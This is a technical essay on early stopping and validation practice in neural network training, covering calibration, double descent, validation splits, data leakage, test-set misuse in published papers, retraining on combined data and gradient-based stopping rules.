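Sometimes it is better not to stop early. *A Reproducible and Extensible Framework for Benchmarking Competing Risks Survival Models* (Sierra, McLean and colleagues, 2026) compared early stopping with training for a fixed 300 epochs, using two neural networks that predict how long patients survive and what they die of. On records of 1,936 breast cancer patients, fixed-length training gave better predictions on nearly every measure. The exception was a ranking score for one network, DeepHit, whose training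 loss contains a similar ranking term.

In that comparison, Sierra and colleagues used early stopping while choosing settings such as the network's size and regularization strength, and they suspect that it biased their choice. The settings they searched included other guards against overfitting, which may have left little overfitting for early stopping to prevent. They made the comparison on only one data set.

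### When validation loss rises but accuracy does not fall

A model's accuracy can improve while its cross-entropy gets worse, or the reverse. The table compares two invented epochs of a two-class classifier. Within each epoch, the model is equally confident in all its answers.

| | Earlier epoch | Later epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the validation set | 90% | 92% |
| Confidence in each answer | 90% | 99% |
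| Validation cross-entropy | 0.325 | 0.378 |
| Cross-entropy after correcting the confidence | 0.325 | 0.279 |

The later model makes fewer mistakes, but each one adds more to the loss. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence leaves 10% for the true class, so its loss is −log 0.1, or 2.3. At 99% confidence the loss is 4.6. The higher loss on the 8% of answers that are still wrong outweighs the benefit of the extra correct answers, so a rule based on the loss would return the earlier model.

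A small run in *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) shows the same growth in confidence. The validation loss was lowest around epochs 4 to 6 and then rose to 1.13, while the training loss fell to 0.16. Between epochs 6 and 9, validation accuracy fell only from 74.8% to 73.6%. Stopping at the lowest loss was also right for accuracy here, but the steep rise in loss made the drop in accuracy seem much larger than it was.

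Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, explain the disagreement by splitting the loss into two parts:

loss = calibration error + refinement error

Calibration error measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies. If only 92% of the answers given with 99% confidence are right, the model is badly calibrated. Refinement error is the loss that would remain after the best possible correction of the probabilities, so it measures how poorly the model tells the classes apart.

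Calibration error and refinement error, the two parts of the validation loss, often reach their minimum at different epochs. Once a network separates the training examples well, it can lower the training loss further by becoming more confident. That confidence is excessive on new data, so calibration error rises, even though refinement error may still be falling. The epoch with the lowest validation loss then minimizes neither error.

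Calibration is easy to repair after training, so Berta and colleagues propose choosing the epoch by refinement error alone. They estimate it with temperature scaling, which raises every predicted probability to the same power, β, and rescales the results to sum to one. After each epoch, the program finds the β that gives the lowest validation loss, and it keeps the epoch where this corrected loss is lowest. In the invented example, a β of about 0.53 brings the later model's confidence down from 99% to 92%, and the later epoch has the lower corrected loss. Temperature scaling doesn't change which answer has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same.

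Berta and colleagues trained two image networks for 300 epochs, ten times on each of three data sets, and applied temperature scaling to the checkpoint they kept from each run. For the smaller network on CIFAR-100, choosing the checkpoint by its loss after temperature scaling lowered the test loss from 1.015 to 0.983 and barely changed accuracy (from 73.2% to 73.0%). On CIFAR-10, it lowered the loss from 0.161 to 0.154 and raised accuracy from 94.6% to 95.1%. It made almost no difference on the third data set, pictures of house numbers.

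On tabular data with at least 10,000 examples, the corrected loss also helped in most cases. Choosing by accuracy often gave poor probabilities, even after temperature scaling. Results on smaller data sets were too noisy to draw a conclusion. Accuracy can therefore be a reasonable guide if only the predicted classes matter, but a poor one if someone will use the probabilities.

Overconfidence probably also explains the image results of Apicella and colleagues. Choosing by cross-entropy left a gap of 0.210 in macro-F1, even with the whole run to choose from. Choosing by C-Loss, which limits the penalty for a confident mistake, left a gap of 0.014.

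### One checkpoint for clean and noisy examples

Even a single measure averages over examples that have different best epochs. Rudenko, Bulgakov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tabular Deep Regression*, built an artificial regression problem in which the labels were noisier in some regions than in others. The network began to overfit the noisy regions before it had finished learning the clean ones. When they gave all regions the same noise, the difference disappeared. As in the linear model, the best time to stop came earlier when there was more noise.

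To measure how much error comes from using one checkpoint for all examples, Rudenko and colleagues divided the examples in seven real data sets into five groups by estimated noise and chose a separate checkpoint for each group. The typical prediction error fell by a median of only 0.18%. With ten groups it fell by 0.11%, perhaps because each group had fewer validation examples to guide the choice. For most purposes, one checkpoint for all examples is good enough.

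### When the error falls a second time

Validation loss sometimes recovers even after a long rise, which breaks the assumption behind patience. In epoch-wise double descent, the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as training continues.

In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained three networks on CIFAR-10 with wrong labels on 30% of the training images. The largest, with seven layers, learned only the correctly labelled images for the first 100 epochs. It then began to fit the wrong labels too, and its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000 before falling again, although the network had by then fitted the wrong labels well. The five-layer network showed no rise in test loss, and the three-layer network overfitted and did not recover within a million epochs.

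With any usual patience, training of the largest network would have stopped before the loss passed its peak. The patience would have to cover both the whole rise and the fall back below the first minimum, because only a new best resets the count. If the loss never falls below that minimum, the extra training gains nothing by the chosen measure.

*Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (Heckel and Yilmaz, 2020) attributes double descent to overlapping error curves. Different parts of a network learn at different speeds, and each part's error falls until fitting noise begins to outweigh learning signal, then rises. Because the parts reach their lowest error at different times, the sum of two such curves can have two minima.

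The linear model from the previous section can produce the same shape. Suppose it has a fast direction with λ = 1 and *x* = 1 and a slow one with λ = 0.001 and *x* = 10. Multiplying each squared weight error by λ gives its contribution to the prediction error, which we can measure in units of σ²/n:

error(t) = [a₁² + (1 − a₁)²] + [10a₂² + (1 − a₂)²], with a₁ = exp(−t) and a₂ = exp(−0.001t)

| Steps at a learning rate of 0.01 | Prediction error | What is happening |
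|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0 | nothing learned yet |
| about 70 | 10.5 | the fast direction is at its best |
| about 460 | 10.9 | the fast direction has fitted its noise |
| about 2,600 | 10.5 | the error is back at its first minimum |
| about 240,000 | 1.9 | the slow direction is at its best |

With a patience of less than about 2,500 steps, early stopping would return the model from step 70, whose error is more than five times the lowest. The first minimum looks convincing because the slow direction, which carries most of the signal, has hardly begun to change.

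In practice, double descent over epochs seems to need unusual conditions. *Regularization-wise double descent* (2022) notes that researchers had seen it in practical set-ups only when some training labels were wrong. People who study it still tend to corrupt labels on purpose, as *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) does with 10% or 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10.

Class imbalance may be another cause of double descent. *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) reports double descent in networks that sorted simulated particle collisions into four classes, when some classes were much more common than others. The same networks did not show it with balanced classes. But the unbalanced data set was also almost nine times as large, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of balance.

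Waiting for a second descent takes a lot of computation, and the descent may never come. Changing the training can remove the rise in error between the two descents. *Regularization-wise double descent* reports that well-tuned weight decay, a penalty on large weights much like ridge, eliminates this rise. Heckel and Yilmaz removed it in two image networks by adjusting the learning rates of different layers so that the layers reached their best points at more similar times. Early stopping then gave significantly better results than before.

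## How should the validation set be chosen?

Every stopping rule depends on losses or accuracies measured on the validation set. The size of that set determines how noisy the measurements are, and its make-up determines whether they predict how well the model will perform in use.

### How many examples are enough?

If a model classifies a share *a* of all possible examples correctly, its accuracy on *n* randomly chosen examples has a standard error, or typical random error, of √(a(1 − a)/n). When *a* is 75%, the standard error is 3.1 percentage points with 200 examples and 0.43 with 10,000.

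Comparing two epochs is easier than it looks from these numbers, because both checkpoints are scored on the same examples, and an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Only the examples on which the two checkpoints differ add noise. If a share *d* of the *n* validation examples switches from right to wrong or wrong to right, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n). The last column of the table assumes that 4% switch.

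| Validation examples | Standard error of one accuracy | Standard error of the difference between two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.1 points | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 0.63 points |
| 10,000 | 0.43 points | 0.20 points |

In the small CIFAR-10 run described earlier, validation accuracy fell from 74.8% to 73.6% between epochs 6 and 9, about 0.4 points per epoch. That difference is two standard errors with 10,000 validation examples, but less than a third of one with 200. So 200 examples can reveal severe overfitting but can't identify the best of several neighbouring epochs. This limitation matters mainly if the retraining run will use the same epoch number.

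A larger validation set leaves fewer examples for training. In *Rethinking Neural Networks With Benford's Law*, Sahu, Java and colleagues (2021) measured the combined effect of more validation data and less training data on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. They trained a small image network 100 times for each validation set size and used validation accuracy to decide when to stop.

| Share held out | Images held out | Mean test accuracy | Standard deviation across runs |
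|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5 | 53.9% | 3.5 |
| 0.16% | 80 | 57.4% | 2.1 |
| 2.5% | about 1,250 | 58.0% | 1.8 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 57.9% | 2.1 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 57.6% | 1.6 |
| 40% | 20,000 | 55.5% | 1.8 |

The optimum is broad, since the difference between holding out 2.5% and 10% of the images is small enough to be chance. These models were never trained on the held-out images. If they had been retrained on the combined data, a large validation set would probably have hurt performance less.

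### A formula for the best share

For models with far more examples than parameters, Amari and colleagues calculated the best split exactly. If a share *v* of *n* examples goes into the validation set and the model has *m* parameters, early stopping leaves an expected loss above the minimum of

excess loss = (2m − 1)/(4(1 − v)n) + 1/(4vn)

The first term grows as the training set shrinks, and the second grows as the validation set shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives

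v = 1/(1 + √(2m − 1))

which is close to 1/√(2m) when *m* is large. With 100 parameters, the best share is 6.6%, or 7.1% by the approximation. The share falls as the model grows because the training set has to determine *m* parameters, while the validation set determines only how far along the training path to stop.

For a model with 100 parameters, holding out the best share of the data for validation gives an excess loss 14% higher than training to the end on all the data. The excess loss is 27% higher with 20% held out, and twice as high with half held out. In simulations with 108 parameters, holding out about 7% worked best, as the formula predicts.

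For large networks, the formula gives absurdly small validation sets. With 10 million parameters, the validation set would be 0.022% of the data, or 11 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. When Sahu and colleagues held out 20 images, mean test accuracy was 56.2%, almost two points below the best. A network with 10 million parameters has 200 parameters per image, whereas the theory assumes many examples per parameter. The theory also assumes that a fully trained model is already close to the true parameters, so stopping at the wrong time does little harm. In a large network, stopping late can add a lot of noise along the directions of low curvature.

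Practitioners mostly use rules of thumb, such as holding out 10% of the data. Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019), in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, tested that rule on a linear classifier of handwritten digits. It worked well when the validation set was used to choose one penalty for the whole model. When it was used to choose a separate penalty for every weight, the best validation set was much larger, and retraining on all the data became essential. Early stopping involves choosing only one number, so 10% is a sensible start if it leaves at least a thousand or so validation examples.

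### Random, stratified, grouped and chronological splits

A random split suits examples that are independent and come from the same source as future cases. It fails if the data contain duplicates, because copies of the same example will end up in both the training and validation sets. The model can then lower its validation loss by memorizing.

To see how copies of training examples in the validation set affect the best epoch, suppose they make up a fifth of the validation examples in the invented run from the first section, and their loss equals the average training loss.

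| Epoch | Training loss | Validation loss without copies | Validation loss with one fifth copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.504 |
| 8 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.512 |
| 9 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.496 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.522 |

The best epoch moves from 7 to 9, and the new minimum at epoch 9 resets the patience count, so training continues past epoch 10. The validation loss of 0.496 at epoch 9 also understates the loss on new examples, which is 0.56.

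Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured how such leaks affect AUC across 2,047 tabular data sets. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Duplicating 10% of the rows across the split raised AUC by 0.013 to 0.026 in models with a high capacity to memorize. Single decision trees, which can fit every training example exactly, gained the most, and the simplest models gained the least.

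A stratified split divides each class in the same proportion. If a class makes up 1% of the data, a random validation set of 200 examples has a 13% chance of containing none of it, and the validation loss would then not measure performance on that class. Stratifying guarantees two examples, which is still very few.

People often deal with a rare class by adding copies of its members, which causes a leak if they do it before splitting the data. In Roth's oversampling experiment, this leak inflated AUC by an average of 0.247 with 50 examples and 0.069 with 2,000. Interpolating between rare examples instead of copying them leaked just as much. Splitting first and adding copies only to the training set prevents the leak.

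A grouped split puts related examples, such as five X-rays of the same patient, in the same set. A random split would put some of the patient's images in the training set and others in the validation set, so a network that learns to recognize the patient's ribs can recall the diagnosis. The network may get better at this the longer it trains, but that doesn't help it diagnose new patients.

Early stopping can end training too soon even when related images leak between the training and validation sets. This happened in *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) with a random split of blood-cell images, which gave a peak validation score of 92.4% but a test score of only 85.6%. The validation score may have levelled off early because so many of the images were easy. A split that accounted for the relations between images, combined with a different training method, gave 88.8% on validation and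 89.2% on test. Because both changed at once, the split may explain only part of the improvement.

A chronological split puts later examples in the validation set. If a model predicts electricity prices, a random split might instead put Monday and Wednesday in the training set and Tuesday of the same week in the validation set. The model can then lower its validation loss by learning peculiarities of that week that will be useless next year, and early stopping may let it keep training on them because the validation loss is still falling.

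To measure this effect, Roth compared random splits with chronological ones, using training sets of the same size. On 14 data sets with genuine dates, random splits raised AUC by 0.023 on average, though only 57% of the data sets showed any increase. On data from an electricity market, the increase was 0.03. On 92 sets of currency prices, which are very hard to predict from past prices, random splits did not inflate the scores. Roth measured scores, not stopping points, but a leak that rewards memorizing probably distorts both.

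The kind of split can also change which model looks best. *TabReD* (2024), which introduced a collection of tabular data sets from industry, compared random and chronological splits of equal size. Boosted trees did relatively better on the random splits, possibly by exploiting the leak. Random splits are still common in research on recommender systems, according to *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025).

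A drawback of chronological splits is that they usually reserve the newest examples for validation, though these are usually the most informative about the future. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) proposes training on the newest data and validating on older data, with a gap in time similar to the one between training and use. Validating on a random sample improved test scores about as much as the proposed split did, but it increased their standard deviation by 154%, compared with 17% for the proposed split. Retraining on the training and validation data combined also lets the model learn from the newest examples.

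### When the data in use will be different

Even a split without leaks can give misleading results if the model will be used on data unlike its training set. For example, LOLv2-Real is a benchmark for networks that brighten photographs taken in the dark. Its test set is the last 100 images, and their labels, the properly lit versions of the same scenes, are 14% darker than the training labels.

Srinivasan (2026), in *What Does LOL Measure?*, trained a network from scratch for 20,000 steps and scored it every 1,000 steps on the test set and on 50 image pairs held out from the training data. For comparison, Srinivasan used an older benchmark, LOL-v1. Its test labels have stronger colours than its training labels but are no darker. Scores are in decibels, where higher is better and a drop of three means the squared error has about doubled.

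| Benchmark and run | Best step on held-out training data | Best step on test data | Gain in test score from choosing on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOL-v1, first | 9,000 | 6,000 | 0.12 |
| LOL-v1, second | 10,000 | 14,000 | 0.08 |
| LOL-v1, third | 11,000 | 8,000 | 0.16 |
| LOLv2-Real, first | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.92 |
| LOLv2-Real, second | 11,000 | 2,000 | 2.03 |

At step 2,000 the network still produced images that were too dark, which happened to suit the darker test labels. Its score on the held-out training data was about three decibels below the best. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap on LOLv2-Real, because choosing the step on LOL-v1's much smaller test set of 15 images gained very little. But the experiment covers only one network and five runs, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

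If users wanted darker pictures, selecting the checkpoint on held-out training data gave the wrong one. But an undertrained network is a poor way to darken pictures. In the same two runs, a simple brightness and colour correction, fitted to the test labels, gained 1.5 and 2.2 decibels, more than the early checkpoint did.

Similar conflicts arise when people adapt an image classifier with only a few labelled examples per class. There may be no examples to spare for validation, so *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) tried using images retrieved from elsewhere. Accuracy on those differently distributed images was highest at the first epoch, while accuracy on the training examples was highest at the last. A score combining the two was highest at epoch 3, whereas their plain average was highest at an overfitted checkpoint late in training.

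The best validation data differ from the training data in the same way as the data the model will be used on. If the training data come from several domains, such as different hospitals, holding out a whole hospital for validation imitates the move to a new one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) describes this method and two others, validating on data pooled from parts of every training domain and validating on data from the test domain itself. When validation data come from the test domain, the paper limits each algorithm to 20 evaluations on them, one for each combination of settings, which rules out using them for early stopping.

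*WILDS* (2020), a collection of data sets with naturally occurring shifts, provides separate validation sets from shifted domains and recommends using them to choose models. It also warns that performance can vary a lot between domains, so a model that does well at one new hospital may not do well at the next.

When no shifted data are available, *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (2024) distorts ordinary validation images instead. Accuracy on the distorted images correlated strongly with accuracy on test data with a real shift. The correlation presumably depends on whether the distortions resemble that shift.

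### Why the best validation score is too good

The lowest of several validation losses is low partly by luck (see the first section). To see how much luck can contribute, suppose the true loss is 0.550 at every epoch and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01.

| Epochs measured | Average of the lowest reading |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.544 |
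| 5 | 0.538 |
| 10 | 0.535 |
| 50 | 0.528 |
| 100 | 0.525 |

All epochs are equally good here, but the best of ten validation readings is still 0.015 too low on average. This bias grows slowly with the number of readings and in proportion to their noise, so using four times as many validation examples would halve it.

Real checkpoints from the same run are similar, and the errors they share don't make one look better than another. The bias from choosing an epoch is therefore usually smaller than the table suggests. Roth found that stopping on the test data raised the measured AUC by 0.008 on average and inflated it in 76% of data sets.

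Choosing between separately trained models on test data had a larger effect. Picking the best of ten settings raised AUC by 0.040 compared with picking one at random. Part of that gain is real, because some settings are better than others. Roth attributes about 90% of the gain to luck with around 2,000 examples, but about 10% with 10,000.

### Separate sets for stopping, tuning and testing

Most projects also use the validation set to tune settings such as the learning rate. If someone tries 20 settings for 50 epochs each and keeps the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, that loss is the lowest of 1,000 measurements. A setting whose validation loss fluctuates more between epochs is more likely to reach a low value by chance, and may be chosen for that reason alone.

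Using one set for stopping and another for tuning removes this advantage. Out of 10,000 examples, 7,000 might go to training and 1,000 each to stopping, tuning and the final test. For each setting, the checkpoint that does best on the stopping set is kept and then scored once on the tuning set. The winner's tuning score is still slightly too good because it is the best of 20, so the test set is still needed.

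The extra set leaves fewer examples for training. Its benefit is probably too small to justify this when only a handful of settings are tuned, but it becomes important with extensive tuning. In an extreme demonstration, Lorraine and colleagues tuned a separate penalty for each of more than 50 million parameters, using 50 training and 50 validation images. The network classified all 100 correctly but did much worse on the test set. After tuning has fitted the validation set this closely, validation error can no longer be used to decide when to stop training.

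The test set must stay out of all these choices, but published research has often broken this rule. In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2021) found 26 relevant papers on neural methods for recommending products or films, published at leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They could reproduce the set-up of 12. For seven of these, the code had used test data to choose the number of epochs or to pick the best scores across epochs.

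In some cases, the code took the best value of each measure separately, possibly from different epochs. A paper could then report a set of scores that no single checkpoint had achieved. One of the seven methods, Neural Collaborative Filtering, became a standard baseline, so its inflated score may have affected later papers.

When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues chose the epoch on validation data and tuned older methods properly, simpler methods could beat 11 of the 12 neural recommenders. They consider poor tuning of the older methods the most striking problem, so the misuse of test data explains only part of the apparent progress. Outside recommender systems, Srinivasan found that the public training set-ups of three well-known methods for brightening photographs also use the test set for validation.

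### Wrong labels in the validation set

Random labelling mistakes make validation accuracy less sensitive to differences between checkpoints, but don't change which one scores best on average. Suppose there are two classes and 10% of the validation labels are flipped at random. A model with true accuracy *a* then scores 0.1 + 0.8*a* on average, so every difference between epochs shrinks by a fifth. Detecting the same difference in true accuracy takes about 1.6 times as many examples.

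Cross-entropy can do worse because it heavily penalizes a confident correct answer when the label is wrong. The table compares two hypothetical checkpoints, each with the same confidence in all its answers.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 98% |
| Confidence in each answer | 90% | 99% |
| Cross-entropy with correct labels | 0.325 | 0.102 |
| Measured accuracy with 10% of labels flipped | 82.0% | 88.4% |
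| Cross-entropy with 10% of labels flipped | 0.501 | 0.543 |

The later checkpoint is far better, but with the flipped labels it has a higher cross-entropy than the earlier one. Accuracy still ranks the two correctly. The temperature scaling described in the previous section would help.

Systematic mistakes are more dangerous, and a larger validation set does not average them out. If the same annotator labelled both sets and always took huskies for wolves, the validation loss rewards the model for learning the mistake, and training may go on too long. If only the validation labels are off, the result can be like that on LOLv2-Real, where the darker labels favoured an undertrained network. When there is money to check only some labels, the validation set is a good place to start, because it is small and every choice depends on it. (Labels from a weaker model raise the same problem, which the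 section on language models discusses.)

### When is cross-validation worth its cost?

Cross-validation divides the data into *k* parts, called folds, and trains *k* models, each with a different fold held out, so every example is used for validation once. Suppose there are 500 examples in five folds and the measured accuracy is 75%. The standard error is 4.3 points with a single fold of 100 examples and about 1.9 points with all five folds, but using all five requires five training runs.

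Cross-validation is worthwhile when data are scarce and a run takes minutes. With 50,000 examples, a single validation set of 5,000 already gives a standard error of 0.6 points, and the extra precision rarely justifies training a large network five times. As with a single split, related examples must be in the same fold and, where time matters, the training data must come from before the validation period.

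Cross-validation can make a score seem more certain than it is, because the folds share most of their training data. The usual 95% confidence interval uses the standard deviation of the fold scores divided by √k, which treats the scores as independent. In Roth's test, such intervals contained the score on a large held-out set only 55% of the time. Without the division, they contained it about 87% of the time.

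Cross-validation gives several estimates of the best epoch, one per fold, while a single split gives only one. If five folds give best epochs of 38, 41, 43, 40 and 39, the stopping point is fairly well determined. If they give 12, 60, 25, 90 and 33, any one of them would be a poor guide to how long the retraining run should last. A later section compares ways of combining the folds' validation curves.

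## How is a model retrained on all the data when nothing is left to validate on?

Once a run with early stopping has identified the best epoch and saved a checkpoint, the validation examples can be used for training. The textbook *Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016) describes two ways to use them: training a new model on the combined data, or continuing to train the saved one.

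### Starting afresh or continuing

Starting afresh works like this:

1. Run early stopping on the training set and note how long the model had trained when its validation loss was lowest.
2. Merge the training and validation sets.
3. Give the model new random starting parameters.
4. Train on the combined data for the length noted in line 1, and keep the final parameters.

The practice predates the book. In lecture notes on neural networks, Riddle (1998) advised people with little data to use cross-validation only for choosing the number of iterations, and then to train on the whole data set.

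Continuing avoids the cost of a second full run:

1. Run early stopping on the training set and return to the best checkpoint.
2. Record the checkpoint's loss on the training set as the target.
3. Merge the training and validation sets.
4. Train the checkpoint on the combined data for a few more steps.
5. Compute the loss on the old validation examples. If it is still above the target, go back to line 4. Otherwise stop.

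In the invented run from the first section, the checkpoint from epoch 7 had a training loss of 0.32 and a validation loss of 0.55. Continued training would stop once the loss on the old validation examples had fallen from 0.55 to 0.32. The model would then fit these examples about as closely as the checkpoint fitted the original training examples. (Using 0.55 as the target would end the run almost at once, because the model is now training on those examples.)

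Goodfellow and colleagues warn that this strategy may never finish, because the loss on the old validation examples is not guaranteed to reach the target. A network large enough to memorize its data will usually reach it, but a smaller model may not. Suppose a linear regression has 100 parameters, 8,000 training examples and 2,000 validation examples, and the labels contain normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. With this much data, the best stopping point is close to the end of training, where the mean squared error on the training set, which becomes the target, averages 1 − 100/8,000, or 0.9875. Training to the end on the combined data brings the error on the old validation examples down to 1 − 100/10,000, or 0.99, on average. That is slightly above the target, but chance matters more than this small gap. The noise in 2,000 labels typically moves their error by about 0.03 in either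 direction, so the run would never end in about half of such data sets.

Wrong labels in the validation set can have the same effect, and so can a learning rate that has already shrunk almost to zero. This strategy therefore needs a limit on the number of steps. Even a run that reaches the target has trained on the original 8,000 examples for longer than was best in the selection run, and without held-out data, there is no way to measure whether the extra training did harm.

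### Twelve epochs or 960 steps?

Retraining from scratch for a fixed length always ends, but "the same length" can mean the same number of epochs or the same number of updates. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, 20% of them are held out, each batch contains 100 examples, and the best epoch is the twelfth. The first run reaches the end of that epoch after 960 updates, while twelve epochs on all the data take 1,200.

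| Run | Examples | Batch size | Steps per epoch | Epochs | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection run | 8,000 | 100 | 80 | 12 | 960 |
| Retraining for the same number of epochs | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 12 | 1,200 |
| Retraining for the same number of steps | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 9.6 | 960 |
| Retraining with larger batches | 10,000 | 125 | 80 | 12 | 960 |

With 12 epochs, the model trains on each example as often as in the selection run but makes 240 more updates. With 960 steps, it makes the same number of updates but trains on each example only nine or ten times. Keeping the number of epochs fixed takes 11% more steps if the validation set was 10% of the data, 25% more if it was 20%, and 100% more if it was half.

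Goodfellow and colleagues write that there is no good way of knowing whether to keep the number of steps or the number of epochs. The patience algorithm in the book's section *7.8 Early Stopping* counts steps, so following it gives 960 steps. Many training programs ask for a number of epochs instead, and a user who copies "12" from one run to the next gets 1,200 steps without having chosen that number.

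The last row of the table keeps both the number of epochs and the number of updates the same by enlarging the batches in proportion to the data. The retraining run still differs from the original, because averaging over 125 examples instead of 100 lowers the variance of each gradient estimate by a fifth. Boosting avoids the choice between epochs and updates because its training length is measured in trees. For other models, whether matching epochs or matching updates comes closer to the best training length depends on how the best epoch shifts with more data, which a later section covers.

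### The learning-rate schedule

Most training programs lower the learning rate as they go, and the schedule usually depends on the planned length of the run. A common choice is the cosine schedule, which sets the learning rate at step *s* of a run planned for *S* steps to

ε(s) = ½ · ε₀ · (1 + cos(πs/S))

where ε₀ is the starting rate. The rate falls slowly at first and reaches zero at step *S*.

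Suppose the selection run was planned for 50 epochs, or 4,000 steps, and the best epoch was again the twelfth, when the learning rate was still 86% of its starting value. If the user then asks for a 12-epoch retraining run, the program creates a new schedule that lowers the rate to zero by epoch 12. The table compares this with three other ways of retraining. Its last column gives the sum of the learning rates over all steps, in units of the starting rate.

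| Run | Planned steps | Steps taken | Final learning rate | Sum of learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection run, up to the best epoch | 4,000 | 960 | 86% | 916 |
| Same steps, original schedule | 4,000 | 960 | 86% | 916 |
| Same epochs, schedule stretched to 50 larger epochs | 5,000 | 1,200 | 86% | 1,145 |
| Same epochs, schedule not stretched | 4,000 | 1,200 | 79% | 1,115 |
| New 12-epoch schedule | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0% | 600 |

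In the linear model, the sum of the learning rates measures how far training has gone. That sum is a third smaller for the new 12-epoch schedule than for the selection run, even though the new schedule takes 240 more steps.

Shortening the learning-rate schedule to 12 epochs does not necessarily make the model worse. Small steps at the end let the parameters settle, which often helps. But the selection run used a different schedule, so its best epoch is a poor guide to how long the new run should be. It is safer to plan the retraining run for 50 epochs, as in the selection run, and stop it after 12. Someone who prefers a schedule that decays to zero can repeat the selection run with several planned lengths and compare the final validation losses.

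Some programs lower the learning rate whenever the validation loss stops improving. A retraining run has no validation loss to trigger these cuts, so the user has to record when they happened in the selection run and repeat them at the same points.

### Stopping when the gradient is mostly noise

Instead of carrying over a number, the practitioner can look for a signal in the training data itself. Mahsereci and colleagues proposed one based on the gradient. Its simplest form uses the whole training set at every step:

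1. For each parameter *k*, compute the gradient on each of the *M* training examples. Call the average g_k and the variance across examples s_k².
2. Compute f_k = M · g_k²/s_k².
3. Average f_k over all the parameters.
4. Stop as soon as this average falls below 1.

The training set is a random sample, so its gradient contains random error. At the parameter values that would be best on unlimited fresh data, the true gradient is zero, but the training gradient usually isn't. The training gradient's typical size there is s_k/√M, which makes f_k equal to 1. A much larger gradient probably reflects a real pattern. Once the gradients are as small as chance alone would make them, further steps mostly fit noise in the sample.

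For example, with 10,000 examples and s_k = 2, the typical random error is 0.02. A gradient of 0.1 gives an f_k of 25, so it almost certainly contains signal. A gradient of 0.01 gives an f_k of 0.25, which chance alone could easily produce.

For training in batches, Mahsereci and colleagues replace *M* with the batch size and use the gradient and variance from the current batch. This makes the test far noisier. Batch gradients vary so much that, on average, f_k can fall below 1 by only the batch size divided by *M*, or about 0.3% for batches of 128 from 50,000 examples, so they smooth the criterion over many steps. They also compute it separately for each layer's weights and biases, which learn at different speeds, and average the results. Estimating the variances increases the computation in the backward pass, the part of a step that computes the gradients, by about 25%.

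The linear model from the second section shows how well the rule can work. Suppose every direction has the same curvature λ and the same *x*, the measure of how much can be learned about a weight. When a share *a* of the gap to the best-fitting weight is still open, the gradient is λaŵ, and the gradients of single examples have a variance of about λσ². The average of f_k is then a²(1 + x). It reaches 1 when a = 1/√(1 + x), which happens at

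t = log(1 + x)/(2λ)

This is exactly half the best time. The next table shows what stopping there costs.

| *x* | Error where the rule stops | Error at the best time | Error after endless training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.931 | 0.909 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.586 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.100 |

The rule prevents nearly all the damage from overfitting when the data are weak, but it does worse than training without early stopping when *x* is above 3.

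In the experiments, too, the rule's usual error was stopping too soon. Mahsereci and colleagues trained a network with about 12 million parameters on handwritten digits and compared their rule with stopping by a validation set of 10,000 images. When each step used the whole training set, their rule stopped too soon and gave a test loss of about 0.12, against 0.09 with the validation set. With batches of 128, it matched or beat the validation set at all three learning rates they tried.

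The gradient rule did best where data were scarce. When the task was to classify breast tumours from 200 examples, holding out 60 for validation gave a loss that fell throughout training, so it never showed when to stop. The rule trained on all 200 and again stopped somewhat early, but it still reached a lower test loss than the model trained on 140 examples did at any step. The rule also did better than holding out data on a collection of 6,412 company web pages with 55,197 features each, even though it stopped when the test loss was only starting to flatten.

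These comparisons combine two advantages, a different stopping rule and more training data. The validation-based models were not retrained on the combined data, which would have made the comparison fairer.

Mahsereci and colleagues point out that their stopping rule assumes overfitting will happen. The rule can measure the size of the random error in the gradient but not its direction. If no point on the training path is better than the last, stopping early leaves the model undertrained. When they chose starting weights to create such a case, the rule stopped training too soon.

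### Newer rules that need no validation set

The idea still has followers. *NeuroPMD* (2025), on estimating probability densities with neural networks, proposes the same ratio of signal to noise in the gradient as a candidate stopping rule. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2025), in *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks*, use the direction of the gradients instead of their size. For each training example, they take the direction in which that example alone would move the weights of the network's last layer, and compute the cosine of its angle with the weights themselves. They then combine these alignments into one score per epoch:

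score = average alignment/(excess kurtosis + 1.2)

Excess kurtosis is zero for a normal distribution and large when a few extreme values dominate. The score is therefore high when most examples push the weights further in the direction the weights already point, and lower when rare examples have too much influence. A falling score suggests that the network has begun to learn quirks of individual examples.

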